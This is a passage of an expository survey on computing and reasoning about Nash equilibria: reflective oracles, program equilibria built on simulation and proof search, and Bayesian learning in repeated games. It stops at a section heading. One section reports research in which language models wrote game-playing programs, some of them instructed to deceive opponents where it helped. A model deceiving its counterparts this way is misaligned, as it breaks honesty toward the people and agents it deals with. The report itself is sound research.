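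Approximating an equilibrium is harder with more players. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) describes a method of Hémon, de Rougemont and Santha that turns a guarantee of α for some number of players into 1/(2 − α) for one more player. Applied to Li and Li's two-player algorithm, it gives about 0.592 for three players. Rubinstein proved that when the number of players can grow, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete for some small fixed ε, even if every player has two actions and interacts with at most three others in a network.

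All these algorithms take the whole payoff table as input. If each of two players knows only his own payoffs, they also have to communicate. Göös and Rubinstein showed in 2018 that for some fixed ε, two players with N actions each must exchange almost N² bits to find an ε-equilibrium. A payoff table has N² entries, so in the worst case the players can do little better than send each other their whole tables.

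## A device that answers some questions at random: reflective oracles

The algorithms in the last section calculate an equilibrium from the payoff table, as an outside observer would. Fallenstein and colleagues instead describe players who predict what an opponent's program will do and then choose an action. The players' programs can consult a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about how likely a program is to print a given output, even if that program consults the same oracle. A forum post announcing a draft of this work, *probabilistic oracle machines and nash equilibria*, credits Christiano with suggesting this kind of oracle.

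Reflective oracles were meant to let game theory do without a special category of players. In the standard theory, a game comes with a list of its players, but in the physical world a player is an object like a rock or a cloud. A program that predicts its environment should be able to treat an opponent as just another part of that environment.

### Questions about probabilities

The programs are Turing machines with two extra instructions. One flips a coin with any rational probability of heads. The other puts a question to the oracle, which answers 1 or 0. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is a program that halts with probability 1 and prints 0 or 1, and p is a rational number between 0 and 1. It asks whether M prints 1 with a probability greater than p. An oracle is reflective if its answers meet two conditions for every query:

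- If M prints 1 with a probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1 for certain.
- If M prints 1 with a probability less than p, the oracle answers 0 for certain.

If the probability is exactly p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer 1 with any probability. Each call uses fresh randomness, so a program that asks such a question twice may get different answers. The probability of answering 1 to each query completely describes an oracle.

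A program M can test the oracle by asking about (M, 1/2) and printing the opposite of the answer. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that M prints 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were less than 1/2, M would print 1 with probability above 1/2, and the first condition would require x to be 1. If x were more than 1/2, the second condition would require x to be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so x must be 1/2. M then prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so neither condition applies and the oracle may answer 1 half the time. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which uses these oracles in a theory of multi-agent learning, points out that every reflective oracle must answer this query with 0 or 1 at equal probability.

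Other programs require other probabilities. If M queries the oracle about (M, 0.3) and prints the opposite of the answer, the oracle has to answer 1 with probability 0.7. If M queries it about (M, 1/2) twice and prints 1 only when both answers are 0, M prints 1 with probability (1 − x)², where x is the probability that the oracle answers 1. Since (1 − x)² has to equal 1/2, x is 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293. The oracle's probabilities can therefore be irrational, like those in some equilibria of games with three or more players.

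A program can use the oracle to estimate any other program's probability of printing 1. It asks about the threshold 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and continues halving the remaining interval with each query. Ten queries give the probability to within a thousandth. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) note that this works even if a threshold equals the true probability. The answer is then random, but either answer leaves the true value at one end of the remaining interval. The oracle thus provides strategy prediction to any precision, but not action prediction, and it gives no reliable way to check that a probability is exactly p.

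In the first section, the program D defeated a predictor that flips coins by going through the predictor's possible coin flips one by one. D cannot do this to the oracle, because no program has access to the oracle's coins. Asking the oracle about its own behaviour does not help either. Let N be a program that asks the oracle the question about the contrary program M above and prints the answer. N prints 1 with probability 1/2, so the query (N, 1/2) is tied as well.

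### A player who asks one question

A player has two actions, 0 and 1. The program W(a) simulates the world with the player taking action a and returns the outcome. The world may contain other players who also consult the oracle. The player assigns each outcome a rational value between 0 and 1 and wants the action with the higher expected value. He cannot estimate the expected values by running W, because the other players in it might be simulating him.

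Instead, he writes a comparison program E. It runs W(1) and W(0) once each to get the outcomes' values, u₁ and u₀. It prints 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, and 0 otherwise. If U₁ and U₀ are the expected values of the two actions, E prints 1 with an overall probability of (U₁ − U₀ + 1)/2. This is above 1/2 if action 1 is better, below 1/2 if action 0 is better, and 1/2 if they are equally good. The player asks the oracle about (E, 1/2) and takes the action whose number it returns.

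The oracle is reflective on (E, 1/2) exactly when the player maximises his expected value. If one action is better, a reflective oracle must answer with that action's number, and the player takes that action. If the two are equally good, either action maximises his expected value. Conversely, if the player never takes the worse action, the oracle's answers to this query satisfy both conditions.

Suppose action 0 brings $20, which the player values at 1, and action 1 brings $15, which he values at 0.75. E prints 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. The oracle has to answer 0, so the player takes the $20. With more than two actions, he compares the first two, then the better of them with the third, and so on.

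The player's program writes out E's text and makes one call, without running E. It therefore always halts, and so does any simulation that contains it, provided the rest of the simulated world halts. This prevents an endless chain of simulations within simulations. The method also defines the effect of the player's action: W(a) changes that action and leaves the rest of the world as it is, including the other players' probabilities. Philosophers call comparing actions in this way causal decision theory, and the same comparison defines a best response.

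With several players, each player i has a comparison program Eᵢ. It simulates the game first with player i taking action 1 and then with player i taking action 0, while the other players' programs choose the other actions. Those programs contain the text of their own comparison programs, which refer back to player i. Kleene's theorem makes these circular references possible. Player i takes action 1 with probability sᵢ, the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (Eᵢ, 1/2). Separate oracle calls are independent, so the players' actions are also independent, as Nash's mixed strategies require.

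By the result for one player, the oracle is reflective on player i's query exactly when sᵢ is a best response to the other players' probabilities. So it is reflective on all the players' queries exactly when s₁, …, sₙ form a Nash equilibrium. Each player asks only which of his own actions is better, and does not have to look for an equilibrium or assume that the others will play one.

### An uneven game of matching pennies

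In ordinary matching pennies, both players mix equally, so it is hard to see whose payoffs determine which probability. In another version, Row gets 1 if both show heads and 1/3 if both show tails, while Column gets 1 if the choices differ. Row's payoff is listed first.

| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row: heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row: tails | 0, 1 | 1/3, 0 |

Let r and c be the probabilities that Row and Column show heads, and let heads be action 1. Row expects c from heads and (1 − c)/3 from tails, which are equal when c is 1/4. Column expects 1 − r from heads and r from tails, which are equal when r is 1/2. The only equilibrium is therefore r = 1/2 and c = 1/4.

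The oracle's answers lead to the same probabilities. Row's comparison program prints 1 with probability (2c + 1)/3, and Column's prints 1 with probability 1 − r. Suppose c were above 1/4. Row's program would print 1 with a probability above 1/2, so the oracle would have to answer Row's query with 1, and Row would always show heads. Column's program would then never print 1, so the oracle would have to answer Column's query with 0. That would make c equal to 0, a contradiction. If c were below 1/4, Row would always show tails and Column would always show heads, which would make c equal to 1, also a contradiction. So c is 1/4. Since the oracle's answer to Column's query therefore varies, Column's program must print 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so r is 1/2.

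Column's comparison program prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, but the oracle has to answer the query about it with 1 only a quarter of the time. Any frequency would be consistent with Column's payoffs, but Row's payoffs require 1/4, because any other frequency would give Row a reason to show the same side every time.

This explains why an indifferent player should mix in the right proportions. Column's program queries the oracle about which action is better and follows the answer, so it doesn't need to derive the probability 1/4 or contain a coin with that bias. The mixing comes from the oracle's random answers. Their probabilities are right because the oracle is defined so that all its answers must be correct together, a requirement the players could not derive from their own payoffs.

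Column cannot break the tie in favour of heads by asking the same question ten times and showing heads if any answer is 1. The comparison programs refer to Column's actual program, so the oracle's probabilities change with it and, by the argument above, c must still be 1/4. The oracle now answers 1 only about 2.8 per cent of the time, which makes the chance of at least one 1 in ten answers equal to 1/4. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) make the related observation that some deterministic strategy is always optimal in any given environment, but programs with a reflective oracle typically cannot compute it.

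A program that ignores the oracle can still be exploited, as in the first section. If Column always showed heads, Row's comparison program would contain this new Column. The oracle would then have to answer Row's query with 1, so Row would always show heads. Column would get 0, instead of the 1/2 that both its old and new programs earn against a Row who shows heads half the time.

Fallenstein and colleagues compare the oracle's two conditions to self-ratification, which the philosophers James Joyce and Allan Gibbard discuss. An action is self-ratifying if it is still the best choice after the player considers what choosing it reveals about the world. Against an opponent who predicts well, flipping a coin passes this test, but showing heads fails because it is evidence that the opponent expected heads.

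### Why a reflective oracle exists

The two conditions must hold for infinitely many queries at once, and many of the programs refer to each other. Fallenstein and colleagues extend Nash's fixed-point argument to prove that some oracle satisfies both conditions for every query. The proof starts with a table that lists, for every query, a probability that the oracle answers 1 and, for every program, a probability that it prints 1. The entries may contradict each other, so the proof defines which corrected tables are allowed.

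For a query (M, p), the corrected probability is 1 if the old table gives M a probability above p, 0 if it gives M a probability below p, and any value from 0 to 1 if the two are equal. For a program M, the corrected probability depends on M's next step, and M's state after that step is treated as a new program. If the step is an ordinary one, M gets the old table's probability for the new program. If it is a coin flip, there are two possible new programs, and M gets the average of their old probabilities, weighted by the coin's probabilities. If it is a call to the oracle, the weights are instead the old table's probabilities for the two answers. If M has halted with output 1 or 0, its probability is 1 or 0 respectively.

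The freedom to choose any value at equality serves the same purpose as indifference in Nash's proof. It allows every value from 0 to 1 at the point where the required answer jumps between them. The allowed corrections of each table therefore form a convex set, and limits of allowed corrections are also allowed. Ky Fan's 1952 extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinitely many dimensions then guarantees that some table is one of its own corrections.

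We must still show that this table gives the programs' real probabilities. Induction on the number of steps shows that its entry for M is at least the probability that M prints 1 within T steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that M prints 0 within T steps. If M halts with probability 1 and prints 0 or 1, these bounds converge to the same value as T grows, so the entry is correct and the oracle's answers satisfy both conditions.

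If M may run for ever, a gap remains between the bounds, and the table may contain any consistent value inside it. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses a definition in which the oracle treats each program as if it printed 1 with some definite probability q between the bounds. For a program that never prints anything, q could be 0.9 or 0.1. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* counts this as a drawback for a player who forms beliefs by averaging over all programs, because programs that never halt then add arbitrary amounts to the forecast. It proposes another oracle that leaves these programs out, but all players must then have the same prior beliefs and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

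Equilibria can also be used to construct oracles. Fallenstein and colleagues start with a finite list of n queries whose programs ask only questions on the list and make at most B calls each. They turn the list into a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two actions. Each query has one main player, whose probability of choosing 1 is the oracle's probability of answering 1. His payoff is p for choosing 0, and his expected payoff for choosing 1 is the probability that the query's program, M, prints 1. He therefore chooses 1 if that probability is above p and 0 if it is below, as the two conditions require.

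The game needs the other players because a program may ask the same question several times and get independent answers, while a main player acts only once. For example, the program above that asks about itself twice and prints 1 only when both answers are 0 leads to a game with five players: the main player, two copies of him and one checker for each copy. The main player gets 1/2 for choosing 0. For choosing 1, he gets 1 if both copies choose 0 and nothing otherwise.

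Each copy gets 1 for matching his checker's choice. The checker gets 1 for choosing 0 when the copy chooses 1 and the main player chooses 0, or for choosing 1 when the copy chooses 0 and the main player chooses 1. If the copy chose 1 more often than the main player does, the checker would do best to choose 0, and the copy would then switch to 0. If the copy chose 1 less often, the checker would choose 1 and the copy would follow. In equilibrium, the copy and the main player therefore choose 1 with the same probability x. The main player is indifferent when (1 − x)² = 1/2, so x is about 0.293, as before.

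For lists of this kind, Nash's original theorem implies that a reflective oracle exists, and any algorithm for finding equilibria can find the oracle's probabilities. Reflective oracles and equilibria are therefore nearly the same thing. This is reassuring about the oracle's consistency, but it also means that the oracle does not make equilibria easier to find.

### One oracle for everyone

Many games have several equilibria, and the definition of a reflective oracle does not determine which one the players reach. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a finite game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle leads the players to it. In the Battle of the Sexes, one oracle answers so that both players choose a, and another so that both choose b. A third answers at random and leads them to the mixed equilibrium.

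The players therefore have to share one oracle. If player 1 consulted the first of these oracles and player 2 the second, player 1 would choose a and player 2 would choose b, and both would get nothing. Each oracle is consistent about programs that use it, but neither describes a game in which the players use different oracles. Wyeth and colleagues write that a reflective oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs about each other. They object to simply assuming a Nash equilibrium, since it is not clear why players would learn to play any particular one. For a game played once, a shared oracle leaves that question open, because it makes the selection before play begins. Canning's players had a similar advantage, because their algorithms were made for the same domain.

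The oracle also lets its users compare the results of two complete simulations of the world with a single query, however long the simulations would take to run. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, stress that a real agent is smaller than the environment that contains it, and so cannot store an accurate, detailed model of that environment. The oracle's users are part of their environment in the sense that other programs can refer to them and predict them, but they have none of these limits on size or time.

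### Approaching an oracle by trial and error

No ordinary program can replace the oracle for every query, even if it flips coins. A program like D could go through the possible coin flips, calculate how the replacement answers a query about D itself, and do the opposite.

The impossibility applies to a device that covers all programs. For uneven matching pennies alone, an ordinary program can serve as the oracle by answering 1 to Row's query with probability 1/2 and to Column's with probability 1/4.

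The fixed-point proof gives no method for finding a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues found a method, and proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their program lists all queries and builds a sequence of drafts. The draft at stage k gives probabilities for the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. To check it, the program runs the machines in those queries for k steps each, using the draft in place of the oracle and allowing for the rounding. A run counts as having no output if it doesn't finish in k steps or makes a query that isn't among the first k. The runs give lower bounds on each machine's probabilities of printing 1 and 0. The draft fails if these bounds show that one of its answers is wrong.

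If the draft passes, the program searches for a draft at stage k + 1 that also passes and changes the earlier probabilities by at most half a rounding step. If there is none, it returns to an earlier stage and tries another draft. It can return to each stage only finitely many times, because each stage has finitely many drafts. It always has a draft left to try, because a reflective oracle exists and its rounded versions pass every check. The sequence of drafts therefore converges. Its limit is reflective because the lower bounds rise towards the true probabilities, so any wrong answer in the limit would have failed a check at some stage.

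Wyeth and colleagues later extended the result to programs with more than two possible outputs. The result also shows that reflective oracles are weaker than they may seem, since a halting oracle would be enough to calculate the probabilities of the reflective oracle it describes to any precision. Conversely, Leike and colleagues prove that no single program can decide the halting problem with every reflective oracle. The random answers remove the information the program would need.

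Leike and colleagues compare a limit-computable function to an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any moment and gives a preliminary answer. A player who has to act at noon can take the program's current answer and flip a coin weighted by the probability it gives. He cannot tell whether the program will later discard that answer, and he has no bound on the error in its probabilities.

In a simple game, he can still learn something from the draft. Suppose the players' queries come early in the list, and their comparison programs almost always finish within k steps. The check at stage k then rules out any draft in which a player would gain much by switching, so players who all follow the same draft are playing an ε-equilibrium. The program reaches stage k after a finite time, so the players can wait for it. But ordinary algorithms can already find an ε-equilibrium in such a game. The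 search for an oracle is more useful when the world contains programs whose running times nobody can bound, but the draft has no such guarantee in that case.

The players also have to use the same draft. If one stops the program before it replaces its answers and the other stops it afterwards, they may fail to coordinate, like the two players in the last section who used different approximations of the same payoff.

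## Programs that simulate each other and stop at random

Programs can take account of each other without a reflective oracle if they can stop at random. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) formalised program games, in which each player submits a program that receives the text of the other programs and returns an action or a mixed strategy. The payoffs are those of the original game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, so no player can gain by submitting a different program.

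In one prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and his opponent gets 0. In a single round without programs, defecting is always best. Tennenholtz's program, like Rubinstein's in the first section, cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. A player who switches to a different program faces a defector and gets at most 1. The programs only compare texts, so they don't need to predict anything. They always halt because Tennenholtz's programming language has no loops.

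He also determined which payoffs program equilibria can give. Each player has a threat point, the lowest payoff that the others can hold him to when he responds as well as he can. A program equilibrium can give any payoffs that the players can reach with mixed strategies, as long as each player gets at least his threat point. Each program contains the agreed strategies and a punishment for anyone who submits a different text. In matching pennies, both threat points are 0, so the theorem yields only the payoff of 0 that both players already get by flipping fair coins.

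Oesterheld objects in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) that the equilibrium is fragile. In an interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), he gives the example of a player who writes "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate". This program has the same purpose as Tennenholtz's but a different text, so the two defect against each other. Even an extra space in one program would cause them to defect.

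### Cooperating now and then without looking

Oesterheld's own program cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with its own text as the input, and copies the resulting action. (Here ε is a probability of stopping, not the possible gain in an ε-Nash equilibrium.)

Two copies of this program halt with probability 1, unlike programs that always simulate each other, because each run has a chance ε of stopping the chain. The chain reaches n simulations with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows. Summing these probabilities over n ≥ 1 gives the average number of nested simulations, (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 when ε = 0.1. The innermost run cooperates without simulating its opponent, and every run above it copies that action, so two copies of the program always cooperate.

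Suppose ε is 0.1 and the opponent always defects. Oesterheld's program cooperates a tenth of the time, so the opponent averages 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, less than the 3 he would get by also submitting Oesterheld's program.

Defecting only sometimes earns him less than always cooperating, even though the simulated run and the real one use separate coins. If he defects with probability q, Oesterheld's program defects with probability 0.9q, and his expected payoff is 3 − 0.7q − 0.9q², which is below 3 for every positive q. The calculation covers every program he could submit that halts, because the simulated copy receives the same input as the real one and so defects with the same probability.

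The programs form an equilibrium only if ε is at most 1/3. Above that, an opponent can gain by defecting occasionally, although always defecting is better than always cooperating only when ε is above 1/2. With ε = 0.4, for example, an opponent who defects a sixth of the time gets about 3.017, compared with 3 for always cooperating. A test against pure strategies alone would miss this gain.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous action. The innermost run corresponds to the first round. Like tit for tat, the program cooperates with an opponent who always cooperates, so it gets 3 when defecting would have earned 5.

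### Matching pennies by simulation

The same method turns other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs. In matching pennies, let each program show heads with probability ε, and otherwise simulate the other program once and make a best response to the simulated action. Player 1, who wants to match, copies the action, and player 2 does the opposite. If h₁ and h₂ are their probabilities of showing heads, then

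h₁ = ε + (1 − ε)h₂ and h₂ = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − h₁).

With ε = 0.1, h₁ is about 0.552 and h₂ about 0.503. Both tend to 1/2 as ε shrinks.

The mixture comes from the random length of the chain of simulations. Neither program contains a fair coin or calculates the probability 1/2. The innermost run shows heads, and player 2's program reverses the result of each simulation it runs. After 0, 1, 2 and 3 simulations, player 1's action is therefore heads, heads, tails and tails, and this pattern repeats. When ε is small, the length varies so widely that heads and tails are almost equally likely.

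Player 1 shows heads slightly too often at ε = 0.1. If his behaviour were fixed, player 2 could earn about 0.105 a round by always showing tails. But player 1's program would simulate player 2's new program and show tails 90 per cent of the time, so player 2 would lose an average of 0.8 a round. Player 2's best alternative is a program that shows heads about 47 per cent of the time, which improves his expected payoff by only about 0.003.

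In the uneven version from the last section, Row should show heads half the time and Column a quarter of the time. Row still does best to copy a known action and Column to do the opposite, so the two programs are the same as before, and both probabilities of heads still tend to 1/2. Column's should be 1/4, but the programs miss this because a simulation returns an action rather than a probability. Row's best response depends on whether Column shows heads more than a quarter of the time, and Row can't determine that from a single sample.

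Even so, neither player has much reason to replace his program. If Row shows heads with probability r, Column's probability of showing heads approaches 1 − r as ε tends to 0. Row's expected payoff then approaches (4/3)r(1 − r), which is highest at r = 1/2. By a similar calculation, Column also does best at 1/2. Row gets 1/3, compared with 1/4 in the equilibrium of the original game, and Column gets 1/2 in both cases. The programs do not reach that equilibrium, but they approach one of the program equilibria that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

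### Two simulations instead of one

Simulating the other player a second time can make a difference. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of a player 1 who has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If he sends it, it doubles to $6, and player 2 can keep everything or return $4. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's once and sends the money if the simulated player 2 returns $4. A player 2 who keeps everything a quarter of the time then averages $2.25, more than the $2 he gets by always returning $4.

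If player 1 instead takes two independent samples and sends the money only if both are fair, any positive probability of greed lowers player 2's average payoff. Both programs halt, because a player 2 who is always fair doesn't need to simulate anyone.

If each program makes two simulations, the process may never halt. Each run stops with probability ε and otherwise starts two new runs, so it starts 2 − 2ε on average. With ε = 0.1, this is 1.8, and the tenth level of simulation contains about 357 runs on average. Let x be the probability that the process halts. A run halts if it stops immediately or if both of its simulations halt, so x = ε + (1 − ε)x². The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε), and x is the smaller one. With ε = 0.1, the process halts with probability 1/9.

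The process is certain to halt only if ε is at least 1/2, and at exactly 1/2 the average number of runs is still infinite. More samples require an even larger ε. If both programs estimated each other's probabilities from 100 independent simulations, ε would have to be at least 0.99, so each program would simulate the other at most 1% of the time. Naive sampling therefore does not let two such programs predict each other's strategies accurately.

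With three players, the problem arises even if each program simulates each opponent only once. Simulating one randomly chosen opponent is sometimes enough. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which programs that do this and copy the result form a cooperative equilibrium when ε is at most 1/3. But this approach fails if player 1 has to punish whoever defected first, because when he sees a simulated player 2 defect, he cannot tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3 in a deeper simulation.

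### Stopping together with shared coins

Cooper and colleagues get these programs to halt by making all the simulations stop together. Every program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, the program acts immediately. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the list.

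Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, so two numbers come before the first one below ε. The program first simulates every player using the list that begins with 0.04, where they act immediately. It then simulates every player using the list that begins with 0.35, where they see what happened with the shorter list, and chooses its own action based on both results. Each simulation uses a shorter list than the run that started it, so the process ends.

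The results look like the history of a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. A program cannot determine whether it is the real one or a simulation, just as a player in that game does not know whether the current round is the last and so has to behave well in every round. Many of the simulations are duplicates, and without further precautions the average running time is infinite for small ε. If the programs store and reuse results, the average is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε, provided that the rules for choosing actions also run in polynomial time.

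With shared coins, the programs can support any average payoffs that the players could get by following a common random signal, as long as each player gets more than his threat point. In uneven matching pennies, for example, the players could use the coins to coordinate, both showing heads 40 per cent of the time and showing different sides the other 60 per cent. Row would get 0.4 and Column 0.6, so both would do better than in the game's only equilibrium.

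The theorem does not apply to ordinary matching pennies, because one player's gain is the other's loss and they can't both get more than 0. Shared coins are also unsuitable for this game, because an opponent who sees them can work out which side they select. Each program also has private coins, but when a simulation uses them, the history records that it did so and omits its action. The other programs can then punish it for randomising on its own.

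### What private coins cannot do

If the programs have only private coins, each draws its own list and the simulations no longer stop together. Cooper and colleagues use a game between three pirates who have 30 gold pieces to show what is lost. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects while the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does, but one lawyer cannot stop a defector.

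If the programs share their random coin flips, it is an equilibrium for all three pirates to cooperate. If one defects, the other two see the same history, so they both hire lawyers, and the defector gets 9 instead of 10.

With private coins, suppose pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, and that all simulations of it within one run act alike, so that looking at several rounds provides no extra information. Each of the other two pirates independently detects the defection with probability 3/4, so they both hire lawyers with probability only 9/16. In the remaining cases, pirate 1 gets 14 if he defects and 10 if he cooperates, for an average of 13. His overall average is 9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75, so he gains by deviating. If the others punish him by defecting instead, he still averages about 10.66.

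Cooper and colleagues prove that no programs can support universal cooperation here if their coins are private, they use each other's code only by running it, and they do not punish by refusing to halt. The coins determine how deep each program's simulations go. A pirate can submit a program that defects only when its depth is at least t, and the other programs detect this only when their own depth is at least t + 1.

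Let t be the greatest depth that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4. To deter pirate 1 from deviating, pirate 2 must reach depth t + 1 with probability at least 3/4. But pirate 2 could then deviate in the same way, and to deter him, pirate 1 would have to reach depth t + 2 with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the choice of t.

Tennenholtz's programs can support this outcome without shared coins, because comparing texts detects every deviation with certainty. Simulation allows harmless differences in the text, but it can miss a deviation that happens only some of the time. In games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, simulation with private coins can support the full range of payoffs above the threat points. Which equilibria simulation can support in general is an open question.

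### Looking for a proof

A program can also try to prove what its opponent will do, an approach Cooper and colleagues trace to Barasz and colleagues in 2014 and Andrew Critch in 2019. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a program searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Two copies of the program cooperate, even though each does so only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that the program cooperates with its copy. If P is provable, the search finds the proof and the program cooperates, so P is true. The system can prove this by analysing the program, so by the theorem it can also prove P. This argument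 ignores the limit on proof length, but Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. The copies cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ.

This is action prediction, and it is never wrong if the proof system proves only true statements. The program therefore never cooperates with a defector, whereas Oesterheld's does so with probability ε. The diagonal argument shows that no program can correctly predict every opponent, but this program can act without a prediction because it defects when the search fails.

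If both programs instead search for a proof that the opponent defects, and cooperate if they find none, the same argument shows that they both defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled what happens when a program that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates meets one that looks for a proof that its opponent defects. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and their proof system treats the two words symmetrically, so the programs must take opposite actions. The program that looks for cooperation never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the other cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues checked the result in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

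Proof-based programs of this kind do not flip coins, so they cannot form an equilibrium in matching pennies, where the loser could do better by flipping a fair coin. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, they can cooperate with programs that use simulation. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, which Oesterheld published in 2022, shows that a proof-based program and Oesterheld's simulation-based program can form a cooperative equilibrium. One version of the proof-based program cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. The proof is simple against Oesterheld's program, because that program either cooperates without simulating its opponent or copies the move it sees in the simulation.

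It is much harder to prove things about less transparent opponents. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, while simulating the network only requires running it.

### Language models as programmers and judges

People have found it hard to write programs that analyse other programs. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three entries in a 2013 tournament between programs that could read each other's code ignored their opponents' code and played at random. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's program in place of formal proofs.

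Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models understand such code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and class names, and 84 per cent when they also scrambled all other names. Models did significantly worse on programs that use randomness. The test involves no mutual prediction, because the opponent is fixed. The researchers obtained the correct answers by running the programs.

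In a second experiment, they had the model Kimi K2 write programs for both players, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In each of ten independent runs, the players submitted new programs ten times, after seeing their opponent's previous code, and each pair of programs played ten rounds. Some players were instructed to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. The programs used the opponent's code most at the first submission. Later programs were simpler and relied more on the history of play, often with variants of tit for tat. Because the rounds were repeated, players could respond to past play instead of reading code, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether models could cooperate in a single round.

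Glass's tournament replaced programs with short texts in ordinary language. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read two of these strategies and applied the first to the second to decide whether the first player would share 60 units equally or take them all. The model applied each of the nine strategies to all nine, including itself, which gave 81 decisions. Mirror, which shares exactly when the other strategy would share with it, scored highest, at 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1 and always taking scored 40.4. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, made the same decision in 79 and 78 of the 81 cases, respectively.

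When Mirror meets itself, its rule is circular, and the text is consistent with both copies sharing or both taking. All three models chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the models and not to the strategy. The judge selects the equilibrium, as a shared reflective oracle does in a game with several equilibria. A judge that chose the other answer would make two copies of Mirror take everything from each other.

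## Bayesian players who learn each other's strategies in a repeated game

The programs in the last section could run or read each other's code. In most repeated interactions, a player has only the record of what the others have done so far. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that players who learn from this record eventually play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium, provided that none of them has ruled out what the others are actually doing. Their initial beliefs about each other can otherwise differ and be badly mistaken.

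The players repeat a finite game infinitely many times and discount later rounds. Each knows his own payoffs, and everyone sees all the actions after each round. Each player starts with a prior belief, which is a probability distribution over the strategies his opponents might use in the repeated game, and chooses a best response to it. As the game goes on, he updates this belief by Bayes's rule, which shifts probability towards the strategies that made the observed actions likely. Every prior also has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the opponents really use. Under these conditions, for every ε above 0, with probability 1 the players eventually reach a round after which their play is close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

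### Why the forecasts improve

Suppose player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 assigns this strategy a prior probability of 1/1000 and assigns the remaining 999/1000 to player 2 flipping a fair coin every round. After ten heads in a row, he thinks it about 51 per cent likely that player 2 always shows heads, and after twenty he is 99.9 per cent sure.

He has to learn this because the product of his forecasts of heads is his prior probability for the whole sequence. That probability never falls below 1/1000, since one of the strategies he considered produces the sequence for certain. If infinitely many of his forecasts were below 0.99, the product would shrink to 0. His forecasts must therefore approach 1.

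The same argument works when the opponent randomises. Let w be the prior weight on the opponent's true strategy. The prior then gives every history at least w times its true probability, so the logarithm of the ratio between the true probability and the prior's is at most ln(1/w). If the true probability of heads in some round is p and the forecast is q, the relative entropy

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

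measures the error of the forecast. It is 0 if q equals p and positive otherwise. The expected errors of all the rounds add up to the expected logarithm of that ratio for the whole history, so their total is at most ln(1/w), however long the game lasts. For w = 1/1000 the cap is about 6.9. A forecast that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.02 to the total, so player 1 can expect at most about 345 such rounds. A much smaller grain of truth costs surprisingly little, because a weight of one in a million only doubles the cap.

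Player 1 learns to predict the opponent's strategy, not the opponent's individual actions. He learns only about situations that arise, so his beliefs about how the opponent would react to a move that player 1 never makes can stay wrong forever.

### From good forecasts to equilibrium play

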